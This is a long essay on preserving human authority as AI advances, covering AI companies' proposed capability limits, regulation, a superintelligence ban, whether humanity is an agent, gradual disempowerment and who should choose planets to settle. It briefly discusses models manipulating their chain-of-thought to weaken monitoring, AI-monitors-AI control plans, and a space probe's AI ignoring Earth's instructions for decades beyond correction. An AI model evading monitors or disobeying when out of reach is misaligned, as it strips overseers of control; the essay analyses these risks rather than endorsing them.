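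Ball told his audience that he would change his mind if companies run by AI began to beat those run by people. In that case, he said, "many foundational tenets of liberalism may well have to go out the ...". This makes his view easier to test than most in this debate. If firms that drop human approval don't outgrow firms that keep it, he will have good evidence that people can use AI to extend their own abilities without giving up control.

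### OpenAI's limits and Kaplan's reply

People who want to keep human authority disagree about how much AI development would have to slow, and whether it would have to stop. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, wrote on 30 November that they would "rather never build superintelligence" than give up human control of the future. They proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. A company would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards before passing each limit. The limits could rise as safety methods improved or as people became more capable. OpenAI presents human empowerment as a reason both to keep building AI and to limit it.

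The first limit on human authority would depend on whether people can still monitor what AI models are doing, and that limit could be close. A model often writes out its reasoning before it answers, and OpenAI has relied heavily on reading that text to monitor the model. The AI Downside quotes Pachocki as admitting that the reliability of this method is "progressively diminishing", partly because models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning.

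As Constantin points out, Altman and Brockman don't say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obey it, or what would happen to a company that didn't. Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on education and technology, called OpenAI's statement a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is a little harsh, because the company has publicly accepted that it should sometimes stop. Still, a limit with no stated threshold and no enforcement is unlikely to slow many companies down.

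OpenAI suggests measuring capability by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text, where lower is better. If a model gives the next word in a sentence a probability of 1/2 and the word after that 1/8, the geometric mean is √(1/2 × 1/8) = 1/4. Perplexity is the inverse of this mean, so the model scores 4, which means it was about as uncertain as someone choosing between four equally likely words.

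Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's scores and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable. For example, a model can learn by trial and error to manage a six-month project without getting better at predicting text. Sutton had a similar objection to treating prediction as intelligence, telling Patel that predicting the next word isn't "a substantive goal" because it doesn't change anything in the world.

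Kaplan also thinks perplexity is easy to game. A company could make a model worse at predicting text without weakening its other abilities. He expects a limit on perplexity to push companies towards more reinforcement learning, a form of trial-and-error training whose effects perplexity largely fails to measure. Kaplan works for a competitor, but his objections don't depend on that. They apply more to perplexity than to limits in general. A combination of tests would probably be harder to game, but companies would have more trouble agreeing on it.

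### Amodei's proposed law

Dario Amodei would rather have governments enforce the rules. He opposes a general pause, but in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) he outlined a law that would make leading AI companies assess their risks, submit to outside testing and admit evaluators to their offices. The government could block training it considered too risky. A company with a much stronger model would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one.

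This fills two of the gaps in OpenAI's proposal, since someone would check on the companies and have the power to stop them. The waiting period also addresses Wiener's worry, because it gives people time to find out what a model does before its successor arrives. But even with the wait, companies could build four to six generations a year if nothing else slowed them down, and evaluators might have only two months to understand a system cleverer than they are.

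David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). He meant that an industry was shaping the rules to suit itself. A company worth hundreds of billions of dollars can easily afford evaluators and lawyers, while a new competitor may not be able to. That is a reason to apply the law only to the most capable models and to have someone other than Amodei write it, but it doesn't show that the danger is imaginary. The more serious weakness is that an American law can't stop a Chinese laboratory, so it would also need a treaty or a similar agreement.

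### Not building superintelligence

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, argues in *Keep the Future Human* (2025) that people should not build superintelligence. He is most worried about systems that combine high intelligence, generality and autonomy. An AI with only one or two of these can remain a tool. A program that predicts protein shapes is extremely good at that but can do little else, and a self-driving car acts on its own but only on the road. A system with all three could replace people in almost any role, and Aguirre doesn't expect its makers to be able to control it. He wants governments to cap the amount of computation that anyone may use to train or run an AI. They could enforce the cap through AI chips, which only a few companies can make.

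A cap on computation would get weaker as researchers found more efficient methods. If the computation needed for a given ability halved every year, a developer would need only about a thousandth as much after ten years. Governments would have to keep lowering the cap, and might eventually have to inspect ordinary computers. A ban would also mean giving up the cures that a superintelligence might find. Aguirre answers that narrower AI tools could provide much of the benefit. This seems plausible for medicine, but nobody knows how much would be lost.

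Mowshowitz thinks this is the only real alternative to handover, because the other plans are worse or unstable. He discusses one by Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at OpenAI, who wants people to use AI to monitor AI. Aligned systems would stay ahead of misaligned ones and use that lead to keep them from becoming dangerous. Barak himself says people will quickly lose control on the current path, so his plan needs a cap on the rate of progress. Mowshowitz writes that he doesn't know a good way to set or implement one.

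If competition would break OpenAI's limits or Barak's cap, it could also break a ban, and a country that cheated would gain even more if everyone else had stopped. But a ban has the big advantage that its inspectors would have to find data centres and catch people who are lying, which inspectors already know how to do. The other plans require somebody to keep control of a machine that is cleverer than the inspectors. I don't think this advantage is decisive, since nobody has ever had to enforce such a ban, but it is the best reason to think Mowshowitz may be right.

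His claim covers only the plans he knows about, and he asks for a better one. The proposals are also more similar than they look. If OpenAI stops wherever people can no longer monitor its models, and nobody ever learns to monitor a superintelligence, OpenAI will never build one. A government with the powers that Amodei proposes could block every attempt as too risky. Either plan could turn into Aguirre's if the safety research failed and someone was willing to stop development.

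### What would follow if machine rule were inevitable

If people really couldn't prevent machines from taking over, nobody would be to blame for failing to, because nobody has a duty to do the impossible. But it wouldn't follow that the takeover was good or that people should hurry it along, just as the fact that everyone dies doesn't justify murder.

It would also matter when and how the machines took over. If it happened in 2135 instead of 2035, people would govern themselves for another century. Sutton accepts some of this. He told Patel that succession could turn out well or badly, and that he wanted any change to be "voluntary rather than imposed on people". Patel agreed with all four of Sutton's steps but still wanted to steer the result. He said a Russian who was tired of the tsar should have asked what kind of change was being proposed before supporting it. People who can still affect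 whether a change is voluntary still have many moral decisions to make.

People in the industry who call machine rule inevitable often seem to mean that it will happen if everybody carries on as they are. That belief can help make itself true. Jedlička compares it to a bank run, in which a sound bank fails because customers expect it to and withdraw their money. Engineers who think superintelligence will come regardless have less reason to refuse to work on it. James O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, also sees self-interest in this claim, because the "prophets" who call superintelligence inevitable add that only they can keep people safe from it. They may believe this sincerely, but it also suits their commercial interest in selling AI.

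Mowshowitz quotes Teslo as saying that some people in San Francisco want an outside force to stop them because they feel unable to stop on their own. Each of them may be right that resigning would change very little. But many people acting together may be able to stop what none of them could stop alone, and a law could stop it for them.

British slave traders argued in the late eighteenth century that if Britain gave up the trade, its rivals would simply take it over. They were partly right, since ships under other flags went on carrying enslaved people to Brazil and Cuba for decades after Parliament banned the trade in 1807. This gave Britain good reason to press other countries to stop as well, which it did, but it did not justify the trade.

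## Whether humanity remains the agent that grows and survives

People who deny that machine rule is inevitable usually offer a more hopeful picture, in which the story that continues is still humanity's, even in a world with superintelligence, and AI is something humanity made and uses, like ships. OpenAI's *Introducing AI Futures* (August 2026) expresses part of this view in its principle that human institutions should keep "primacy in the direction of world affairs".

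The picture combines three claims: humans survive, their capability grows, and their choices settle the general direction of what happens. These claims need not all be true together. Suppose a man ran a shipping company with two ships. Hired managers now run it with two hundred, while his grandchildren live on the dividends and never read the accounts. The family has survived and can afford far more than he could, but it no longer decides where the ships go. If the grandchildren had kept to two ships and run them themselves, they would have had control without growth. People can even keep a kind of control without surviving. Alfred Nobel died in 1896, and committees still award prizes on the terms he set in his will.

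Supporters of handover to AI also promise survival and growth, often more of both than their opponents do. The human-centred view differs from theirs in its claim about authorship, that humanity should direct its own future. This is also the hardest of the claims to make sense of, because an author normally forms an intention and carries it out, and it isn't obvious that humanity can do either.

### Is humanity an agent?

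Christian List and Philip Pettit's theory of group agents offers a way to check, because it sets the same conditions for people, robots and companies. List (2021) restates them in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*. An agent has beliefs about how things are, has desires or goals about how things should be, and can act to pursue its goals in line with its beliefs. For example, List believes there is tea in the kitchen, wants some, and goes to get it. According to *A Constitutive Account Of Group Agency* (2016), he and Pettit treat the conditions as necessary and jointly sufficient, so something is an agent if and only if it meets them all.

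A company easily meets the conditions for being an agent. Its accounts record what it believes about its finances, its board adopts a target, and its staff carry out the board's decisions. Humanity has only rough equivalents. Its nearest equivalent to an official belief may be the summaries of the UN's climate panel, which government delegates approve line by line, but those cover only one subject. It has stated goals, such as the UN's development goals, but many of its members work against them. It has sometimes acted, most impressively against smallpox. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union proposed a worldwide campaign in 1958, the United States later gave money and experts, and the World Health Organization declared the disease eradicated in 1980.

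List would not count such a joint effort as enough to make humanity an agent. When villagers cooperate to provide a public good, he says, the agents are still the individual villagers. He thinks we have reason to believe in a group agent only when we can't explain what the group does without one. Economists have to treat a firm as pursuing profit to explain its behaviour, but historians can explain the end of smallpox through the actions of governments, officials and vaccinators. By this test humanity is not an agent today, though it could become one.

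Pettit (2023) distinguishes five elements of group agency, including an authorised voice and a capacity for commitment, and humanity is weak in both. In 1977 the two Voyager spacecraft left Earth with a recording in which Kurt Waldheim, the UN secretary-general, sent greetings "on behalf of the people of our planet", although nobody had asked them. Waldheim could not have accepted an offer from aliens on humanity's behalf either, because he had no power to commit even one government.

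Some philosophers are sceptical about group agents in general. Spiegel (2026), in *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals*, contrasts List and Pettit's theory with an account based on the psychologist Michael Tomasello's research, in which individuals synchronise their intentions. Spiegel asks whether groups really exist. If they don't, France is not an agent either. But French people still decide much of what happens in France, which suggests that authorship might not require a group agent.

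### Ord's adolescent

The philosopher Toby Ord often writes as though humanity were an agent. In *The Precipice*, Ord (2020) argues that the greatest risks to humanity's future come from human action, and concludes: "Whether humanity survives this era is thus a choice humanity will make."

The story that opens Ord's book fits badly with the idea that humanity is the author of its future. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban Missile Crisis, the captain of the Soviet submarine B-59 wanted to fire a nuclear torpedo at American warships, and the political officer agreed. On any of the other three submarines in the group, their agreement would have been enough. But the flotilla's commander, Vasili Arkhipov, happened to be on board, and he refused. One man made that choice, while about three billion other people knew nothing about it. Ord's sentence works better as a claim that people, rather than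 asteroids, cause the greatest dangers and can reduce them. This is a weaker claim than authorship, because people can cause things that none of them chose, such as traffic jams.

Ord (2020), in *Why it's time for a new ethical perspective on humanity*, concedes that humanity "is not a coherent agent", but replies that the same is true of all collective agents, and that we still speak of a company's interests or a country's priorities. List agrees that disagreement doesn't prevent agency, since a company can still act when its board splits five to four. But Ord's reply doesn't quite resolve the difficulty, because humanity has no equivalent of a board to make its decisions.

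*Civilizational Virtue, Civilizational Autonomy, and Existential Risks* (Sandberg, 2025) quotes a passage in which Ord describes humanity as a group agent made up of everyone who ever lives, with virtues and vices of its own. Ord allows that this may be only a useful way to diagnose weaknesses. For most of his purposes, he doesn't need humanity to be literally an agent. A health minister can likewise say that the country drinks too much without believing that the country is an agent.

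Ord's comparison between humanity and a single human life is riskier. A typical species lasts about a million years and ours is about 200,000 years old, which is equivalent to 16 in an 80-year life, so he calls humanity an adolescent. But *The Precipice* also points out that the Earth will stay habitable for hundreds of millions of years, and places humanity in its "earliest infancy". If the species lasts another 500 million years, it is now about 12 days old on the same scale. Parents let a 16-year-old make many decisions that they would never leave to a newborn, so we can't use the comparison to judge how much authority humanity is ready for.

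Ord adds that humanity, unlike a real adolescent, has no "caring guardian". A supporter of handover could answer that an aligned AI would be one. But Ord describes a society as gradually granting its young the freedoms of adulthood, and a permanent handover would never grant humanity those freedoms.

### Ways for humanity to become an agent

Sandberg thinks humanity's capacity for autonomy is currently questionable, mainly because its institutions have too little control over a "semi-anarchic" system of states. He sees agreements such as the 1987 Montreal Protocol, which protected the ozone layer, as signs that humanity could later become an autonomous agent. Aligned AI might be part of that agent, or even coordinate it.

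Using AI to help humanity act as one could leave people with less control over their future. Suppose an AI studied everybody's opinions each night, worked out a compromise and persuaded every government to adopt it. Humanity would act as one for the first time. But there are nearly always many possible compromises, and the AI would have picked one. Unless people could examine and change how it picked, humanity would become a single agent but would no longer be the author of its own decisions.

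In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, the political theorist Hélène Landemore (2026) proposes a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of AI companies and national governments. If its organisers drew 1,000 members at random from the world's population, about 180 would come from India, 170 from China and 40 from the United States. They would have a better claim than Waldheim to speak for the planet, but they could not commit it to anything until governments agreed to carry out their decisions.

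### A set of agents with no outside ruler

Perhaps humanity can be the author of its future without being a single agent. On this view, it need only be a set of agents, such as people, towns and nations, none of which is ruled by anything outside humanity. Nobody designed the English language, for example, but its speakers have made it what it is without organising as a group.

This is probably the most defensible version of the claim, because it requires no world government. But free agents can still produce an outcome that none of them wanted. Sandberg observes that nobody really desires climate change and that no individual could cause it. People in this case are authors only in the thin sense that their actions add up to the result. To be authors in a stronger sense, they must be able to notice a bad result and correct it together, as they did with the ozone layer. They could do that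 occasionally without being a permanent group agent.

Ruling out control from "outside humanity" also doesn't guarantee that people govern themselves. Kim Jong Un is human, so North Korea meets that condition, but its people have no real say in what happens there. Machines might not come from outside, either. If every country let its own AI take over its ministries one at a time, people would no longer govern any country, even though no foreign power had conquered one.

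### AI as an instrument

If AI designs a drug that no person could have designed, it is unclear whether human capability has grown or only the AI's. Dean Ball hopes that people themselves will grow. The Harvard Crimson reports that he told an audience at Harvard people could become a new kind of man, "not a transhuman, but a man expanded". His employer, OpenAI, has expressed a similar aim. *The "Merge" With AI Has Already Begun* (Torres, 2026) quotes a post from May in which Sam Altman wrote that the company wants to build tools to "augment and elevate people".

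An excavator driver can move far more earth than a labourer with a spade, though her arms are no stronger than his. It makes sense to say that she can do more, despite her dependence on the machine, because she decides where to dig and can see whether the hole is in the right place. Ord points out that people who had to learn everything anew in each generation could not make even a crude iron shovel. He thinks humans stand apart because they pool knowledge with one another and with earlier generations, so human capability has never been only what one person can do unaided.

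An AI expands people, as an instrument does, if they supply the purpose and can judge the result. A mathematician who asks an AI to prove a theorem she has been stuck on for ten years does both, especially if she can follow the proof. Someone who asks the AI to do some interesting mathematics is more like a patron, such as Pope Julius II, who did not become a painter by paying for the ceiling of the Sistine Chapel.

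Judging an AI's work will get harder as AI improves. A minister can tell whether a bridge is standing, but if an AI gives her a fifty-year plan for the economy, she may be unable to tell whether it is brilliant or disastrous until it is too late to change it. It would be odd to say that an adviser she can't assess has increased her own powers.

### AI as part of the mind

In *The Extended Mind* (1998), the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers imagined Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes down what he learns in a notebook he always carries. When he wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art in New York, he looks up the address in his notebook, while Inga, whose memory is good, recalls it. Clark and Chalmers argued that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, so some of what Otto believes is in the notebook. They held that when something outside the head does a job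 we would call thinking if it happened inside, it is part of the person's thinking.

If an AI could be part of someone's mind in this way, its growth would be that person's growth. But the notebook counts as part of Otto's mind because of how he uses it. It is always with him, he can consult it easily, he automatically trusts what he reads there, and he accepted each fact at some earlier time, which is why he wrote it down. (Clark and Chalmers weren't sure that this last condition was essential.) An AI on a phone can be as available as a notebook, but if it works out something new overnight, its user has never accepted that conclusion.

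As a person's trust in her AI becomes more automatic, it becomes more plausible that the AI is part of her mind but harder to argue that she is deciding anything. The benefits official who approved 2,000 recommendations a day trusted her AI almost as completely as Otto trusts his notebook. If the AI were part of her mind, she could say that she had made all 2,000 decisions herself, which seems wrong.

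Otto's notebook also belongs to him and has no aims of its own, whereas a company may own an AI that a billion people use and change it for all of them in an afternoon. Clark and Chalmers noted that, on their view, interfering with someone's surroundings can sometimes be as serious as interfering with the person. Changing the AI might therefore be closer to interfering with its users' minds than to updating an app. For AI to count as growth of people's own minds, they would need roughly as much control over it as Otto has over his notebook, including the power to remove things from it.

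### AI as descendants or as half of a merger

Hans Moravec called robots the children of human minds, and families do take credit for what their children achieve. But for machines to be humanity's heirs in a sense that people would care about, they would have to carry on things that people value, and people would have to pass these on willingly. Being made by people can't be enough, because people also made nuclear weapons, and nobody would say that humanity lived on in the weapons that destroyed it. Even if the machines met both conditions, their growth would not be humanity's survival. A man does not survive because his daughter becomes prime minister after his death, though her success may make his life a successful one.

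A merger would avoid this problem if people lived on as part of the result. *Humanity's Next Leap*, an earlier essay on Ball's newsletter, predicts an "accelerated fusion of man and machine", without which people would struggle to keep their grasp on the world. It quotes Altman, who expected what he called "the merge" in 2017. The result sounds much closer to a transhuman than to Ball's "man expanded". Mills notes that Elon Musk has also backed technology to amplify the brain with computing power, so that humans keep an advantage.

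A merger counts as human growth only if the human part continues to matter. An implant that thinks a thousand times as fast as the brain does in one second what would take the brain nearly 17 minutes. This difference doesn't by itself make the brain unimportant, since a driver controls her car while supplying almost none of its power. It matters more whether the brain still directs the implant, or whether the implant acts on a prediction of what the brain would have wanted and the brain finds out afterwards. The human contribution can also disappear over time, as it did in chess partnerships between grandmasters and computers, where the grandmaster eventually had nothing to add.

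### People kept like Labradors

Musk's prediction that people will become "like pet Labradors" is a useful test because Labradors do well by many standards. Dogs outnumber wolves by thousands to one, and vets cure them of diseases that would kill a wolf. A dog, Laika, orbited the Earth in 1957, more than three years before any human did, though she died within hours. But people don't regard dogs as a spacefaring species, because humans put Laika in the capsule for their own purposes.

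Humans in the care of a superintelligence might live to 150 and have homes on Mars. They would have survived, but the superintelligence would have achieved all of this for them. Their capability would have grown only in the way that the dog Laika's did when Soviet engineers sent her into space. We therefore can't tell from life expectancy or the number of inhabited planets whether humanity is still in charge.

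Asking people whether they were content wouldn't show whether humanity was still the agent that grows and survives. Over many generations, breeders selected Labradors for their willingness to please. A superintelligence that influenced what people learned and whom they married for three centuries could produce humans who were as happy with their position as Labradors are with theirs.

Ord's definition of an existential risk includes extinction and anything else that would destroy humanity's long-term potential, such as a "failed world" with no way back. Whether a permanent, comfortable life as pets would be a failed world depends on what the potential is for. Ord mentions enough time to end disease, poverty and injustice, and to reach heights of flourishing that nobody can imagine today. A good owner could end disease and poverty, but if it is unjust for someone else to decide everything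 for humanity, the owner could end that injustice only by giving up ownership.

### A civilisation of uploaded minds

Suppose that by 2150 everyone has freely chosen to have their brain scanned and run as software, and that the scan destroys the body. Ten billion uploads now hold elections, write operas and design their own computers, and nothing else governs them. Humanity's growth and authorship look fairly secure, but whether humanity has survived is in doubt.

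Everybody died in the scanner if a person is a living human animal, but they may all have survived if a person is a continuing pattern of memories, character and intentions. But suppose one scanner fails to destroy the body. A woman gets up off the table, and an upload in the computer also remembers lying down on it. They can't both be her, because they will soon be leading different lives. If a technician offered to destroy her body on the grounds that she was already safe in the computer, she could reasonably refuse. Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that cases like this show identity matters less than people think. In his view, it matters that someone carries on her memories and character, even if that person isn't strictly her.

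Whether humanity survives is a slightly easier question than whether the woman does, because humanity has always consisted of people who die and others who take their place. The uploads could therefore be humanity even if none of them is the same person as anyone who was scanned. To count as humanity, they would at least have to be conscious, and would probably also have to lead recognisably human lives. *How to prevent the coming inhuman future* describes "making sure that humanity remains human" as the most ignored of the obvious long-term goals, and one that the average person would care about.

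Uploads could drift away from this without any single shocking change. They might delete grief, then boredom, then the wish to be a separate individual. Economic pressure could also cause the drift. In *The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson expected most uploads to be copies of fewer than a thousand people, because employers would want the most productive workers. Those copies might be as human as anyone alive today. But if they outvoted everyone else, fewer than a thousand people would, in effect, control a world that eight billion had shared.

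### One post in a hundred each year

A simple model of gradual disempowerment starts with people holding every post that carries authority over others, such as judge, minister, general or regulator. Nobody seizes any posts, but each year 1% of those that people still hold pass to machines, in every case because the machine is better at the job. After *n* years, people hold a share of 0.99ⁿ, which is half after 69 years, 37% after a century and 5% after three centuries.

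Some posts matter much more than others, so humanity did not necessarily stop being the agent in year 69, when machines took their half-millionth post. Humans may still be in charge after three centuries if the 5% of posts they still hold include a parliament and courts that can dismiss any machine, and if the people in them understand their decisions and have real alternatives. But if the 1% of posts that pass to machines in the first year include command of the armed forces, humans might have lost control by the end of that year.

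A better candidate is the last year in which people could have taken the posts back, which depends partly on who still knows how to do the work. A judge who was 35 when a machine took her place would be 75 forty years later, and by then almost everyone who had done such a job would be retired or dead. The first posts might therefore be hard to recover by year 41, when people still hold 66% of the total. Even this isn't a sharp point, because the chance of success would fall a little every year, and people would learn their chances only by trying.

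The same puzzle arises with a heap of sand. Removing one grain never seems to turn a heap into something else, but if you keep going there is no heap. So the lack of a sharp point of change doesn't show that humanity remained the agent throughout, or that there was nothing to lose.

Group agents can survive the replacement of all their members, which is a problem for anyone who wants humanity to be a group agent. The Bank of England is still the same bank it was in 1694, although none of its original staff remain. If machines replaced its current staff one by one, it might still be the same bank with no people in it. A world government that called itself Humanity could likewise keep its charter, goals and official voice for three centuries while machines filled nearly every seat. The agent would have survived and grown and would still direct events, but people would no longer direct them.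 A human-centred view therefore has to protect people's place in the institutions that make decisions, not only the institutions themselves.

The lack of a sharp point matters a great deal in practice, because in any given year a sensible person could say that another 1% makes no difference. People often deal with this kind of problem by setting a somewhat arbitrary limit. A driver just over the legal limit for alcohol is hardly more dangerous than one just under it, but the police can enforce the limit. People could decide in advance that humans will always hold the posts with the power to appoint and dismiss the others, and could keep training enough judges and generals to take back the rest. Such a limit would be much easier to agree on in year 10, when people still hold 90% of the posts, than in year 150, when they hold 22%.

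## Who should choose which planets humans inhabit

On Earth, people could reserve for themselves the posts with the power to appoint and dismiss all other officials. That rule would be much harder to enforce on another planet, where the nearest human judge might be years away, so settling space is a hard practical test for human-centred views. It raises four questions: who surveys the planets, who travels to them, who chooses between them, and for whose sake anyone settles them.

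The British settlement of Australia shows how widely answers to this question can differ. James Cook and the botanist Joseph Banks surveyed Botany Bay in 1770, and Banks later recommended it. Ministers in London chose it, largely to relieve Britain's crowded prisons. The convicts sent there had no say, and nobody consulted the Aboriginal people who already lived there. When the fleet arrived in January 1788, its commander, Arthur Phillip, found too little fresh water and moved everyone to Sydney Cove within days. Ministers had wisely allowed him to pick another site nearby, since a letter to London and its reply would have taken more than a year.

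An AI that surveyed planets would have no more authority over them than Joseph Banks had over New South Wales. On a human-centred view, machines can do the surveying, and perhaps the travelling, as long as people choose which planets to inhabit.

### A world ranked 400th

The argument for letting human settlers choose has three premises:

1. The people who settle a world, and the children they raise there, will live with the result of the choice.
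2. Those who have to live with the result have the strongest claim to choose.
3. Which world is best for them depends on what they want from life as well as on what is safe.
4. So the settlers should choose their world, even if an AI knows far more about the worlds than they do.

Suppose an AI ranks 1,000 worlds for a group of 10,000 settlers. On the top-ranked world, they would live in tunnels, and their settlement would have a 98% chance of surviving its first century. They prefer the world ranked 400th, where the chance is 95%, because they could walk beside a sea there with only a breathing mask. If everyone dies when a settlement fails, choosing that world means 300 more deaths on average. That is a lot, but people on Earth also accept danger to live where they want. About three million live close enough to Vesuvius for an eruption to threaten them.

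A world's rank depends heavily on how the AI weights different qualities. Suppose it scores worlds out of 100 for safety and for surroundings. The first world gets 98 for safety and 10 for surroundings, and the 400th gets 95 and 80. If surroundings count for 2% of the total, the first world wins by 96.2 to 94.7. If they count for more than about 4%, the 400th world wins. No survey can establish whether a sea is worth 2% or 10%, so whoever sets the weights has already made much of the choice.

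A supporter of machine choice could reply that an AI that really understood the settlers would have allowed for their love of the sea and ranked that world first. It might, and its advice would then be excellent. But the settlers can easily be asked what they want. If the AI overruled them, it would be relying on its prediction of their answer instead of the answer they gave, and some of them may not know what they want until they have argued about it.

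The settlers' children are a more serious difficulty, because they will live with the choice but have no say in it. On long voyages, the people who choose may die before arriving. At a tenth of the speed of light, a ship would take 200 years, or about eight generations, to reach a world 20 light years away. Parents on Earth also choose homes for their children, but a court can intervene if the home is dangerous enough. People could likewise set a minimum standard, such as a 90% chance that a settlement would last a century, have the AI rule out every world below it, and let the settlers choose among the rest. A ship on a long voyage could head for a star with several suitable worlds, so that the generation that arrives can choose among them.

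Under the all-affected principle, people who stay behind also have a claim. A settlement that could steer asteroids could threaten Earth, which gives people on Earth a reason to demand a say in whether the settlers go and what they take with them, but little reason to demand a say in whether the settlers live by a sea or in a tunnel.

### Sending machines alone

Giulio Prisco, a writer on space and AI, questions whether people should settle space. In *Should we still want biological space colonists?* (Mindplex, 2025), he argues that once conscious robots with human-level intelligence exist, sending people will look inefficient. Robots can withstand vacuum and radiation, and they need no air, food or sleep. If one breaks, a backup of its knowledge survives elsewhere. He calls them "mind children", Moravec's phrase, and thinks he could identify with robots in space as he now does with younger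 astronauts.

Martin Rees argues mainly from cost. In InsideHook's *What's Lost When Robots Replace Astronauts* (2023), he estimates that sending people back to the Moon would cost $90 billion and sending them to Mars would cost trillions, while robots keep getting better and cheaper. Robert Zubrin, who founded the Mars Society, replies in the same article that the crew of Apollo 17 achieved more in three days on the Moon than Mars landers had in a decade. Ian Crawford, a planetary scientist, adds that the Curiosity rover is 13 times slower than a crawling human. These comparisons were fair in 2023 but are a poor guide to the robots of 2050, which are closer to what Prisco has in mind.

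Cost and safety affect who travels, but a government that sent only robots could still choose where they went, as governments do with Mars rovers today. Arguing that robots should choose because they are cheaper to send requires the further claim that they should settle worlds for their own sake. Prisco seems to accept this claim, since he writes of the mind children that "the universe belongs to them". If his robots are people, the argument from the 400th world applies to them as it does to human settlers. They would have the strongest claim to choose the world because they would live there and bear the result. Humans would still have to decide first whether to create such robots and send them.

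In Mindplex's *Should we still want biological space colonists (Part 2)?* (2025), Prisco proposes that biological humans settle several planets this century and expects machines to go further later. He supports human and robotic expansion in parallel, because his forecast could be wrong and because crewed missions draw young people into science. One of his readers suggested transmitting uploaded minds into robot bodies on Mars. The minds would arrive within minutes, though the original people might still be on Earth.

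### What a human crew would add

Nick Nielsen, in an essay for the website Centauri Dreams, makes a scientific case for human crews, which are more often defended by appeal to the spirit of adventure. People know more than they can put into words; they recognise a friend's face, for example, without being able to say how. Scientists have formalised only part of what human senses and minds can do, and a probe can measure only what its designers thought to measure. Astronauts who have seen the whole Earth from space report a profound experience, known as the overview effect, which no theory yet explains. Nielsen expects people to have more experiences of this kind farther out, for example when they see the Milky Way from outside.

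He distinguishes instruments that sharpen a sense, as a telescope does, from those that take the whole observer somewhere new, as a starship would. He accepts that robots and people would contribute different kinds of knowledge, so his argument shows that sending only machines would lose something, but not that avoiding this loss is worth trillions of dollars. A brief visit might also provide the experience just as well as a settlement would.

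His point about unspoken knowledge is more useful for choosing a world. A couple who have read the surveyor's report on a house still want to walk round it, and may reject it for reasons they can't name. Similarly, settlers who had stood on the 400th world might know something about it that the AI's ranking left out because nobody had managed to put it into words. This favours letting people visit a world before they commit to it, where distance allows.

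### Taking the rest of life along

In *The Future Of Space Is More Than Human*, Harvard planetary scientist Robin Wordsworth says he would rather extend the whole biosphere beyond Earth than choose between robots and people surrounded by life-support machinery. He would begin with enclosed ecosystems on the Moon, Mars or water-rich asteroids.

His reasons are partly practical. Each astronaut on the International Space Station needs more than a tonne of supplies from Earth every year. In the early 1990s, eight people sealed themselves inside Biosphere 2, a complex in Arizona with its own rainforest and coral reef, and struggled with unstable carbon dioxide levels and conflicts within the group. The complex covered just over three acres, or about 0.15 hectares per person. By Wordsworth's figures, a person in an industrialised country typically depends on 3 to 10 hectares. Even at 3 hectares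 each, 10,000 settlers would need 300 square kilometres of productive land.

Robots also depend on Earth. Wordsworth points out that no machine in space has yet gathered raw materials and used them to repair itself and grow, as bacteria do all the time. The quartz sand that manufacturers turn into silicon chips is common on Earth but rare elsewhere in the solar system. An AI could eventually solve these problems, but until then a settlement without people would need people on Earth.

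Wordsworth also wants other living things to spread to new worlds for more than their usefulness to people, which could make it harder to choose a world. Carl Sagan thought that if Mars has life, even just microbes, people should leave the planet to that life, according to The Space Review's *How we settle Mars is more important than when*. Wordsworth's forests might kill those microbes. An AI could predict what the forests would do to them, but somebody would have to decide how much the microbes matter.

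### Terrans and Cosmists

In *The Artilect War* (2005), the AI researcher Hugo de Garis predicted that a dispute over whether to build "artilects", his term for godlike artificial intellects, would lead to a war late this century that would kill billions of people. His "Cosmists" want to build artilects as the next step in evolution, and his "Terrans" want to stop them because artilects might exterminate humanity.

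De Garis reasoned that neither side could risk giving way, because the survival of the species was at stake. But high stakes can also lead enemies to negotiate. In 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union, which each had enough nuclear weapons to destroy the other, agreed not to put any in orbit.

Dividing the planets peacefully, with the Terrans keeping Earth and the Cosmists building their artilects elsewhere, would protect the Terrans only if the artilects stayed away. The Terrans could not inspect a laboratory four light years from Earth, so they would have good reason to stop the Cosmists from leaving. The Cosmists' claim to choose their own world is much weaker when they plan to build something there that could reach Earth.

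### Minutes to Mars, years to Proxima

Distance limits how many decisions people on Earth could make for a settlement on another planet. Mars is between about 55 million and 400 million kilometres away, so a radio signal takes roughly 3 to 22 minutes to get there. A question and its answer take about 6 to 44 minutes.

Proxima Centauri, the nearest star to the Sun, is 4.24 light years away. A probe travelling at a tenth of the speed of light, far faster than any spacecraft so far, would take about 42 years to get there. Its first report would reach Earth more than four years later. After that, anyone on Earth who sent the probe a question would wait about 8.5 years for the answer.

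| Decision | On Mars | At Proxima Centauri |
|---|---|---|
| How to land or seal a leak | Whoever is there decides | Whoever is there decides |
| How to treat a slow illness | Doctors on Earth can advise | Whoever is there decides |
| Which site or world to settle | Can wait for Earth | Can wait, if the ship can spend 8.5 years in orbit |
| Whether to transform a planet's climate | Can wait for Earth | Can wait, or people can set a rule before launch |

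The speed of AI is a good reason to let it handle urgent tasks such as sealing leaks, but a poor reason to let it choose which planets humans inhabit. A landing on Mars takes about seven minutes. If a signal takes eleven minutes to reach Earth, the craft has landed or crashed before anyone there learns that its descent has begun, so a computer or pilot on board has to be in charge. Choosing a planet rarely has to happen that quickly.

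People could keep the choice even at Proxima by ordering a probe to survey the planets, report back and wait for an answer. The philosopher William MacAskill describes something similar in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). A spacecraft would carry an AI and tiny robots to build an industrial base and radio telescopes for receiving further instructions.

Those instructions would be hard to enforce. If the AI ignored them, people on Earth would find out 4.24 years later, and a second ship at the same speed would need another 42 years to get there. For almost 47 years, nobody from Earth could stop it. Because people on Earth could not take the decision back, they would not really be delegating it, only giving the AI rules in advance and trusting it to follow them.

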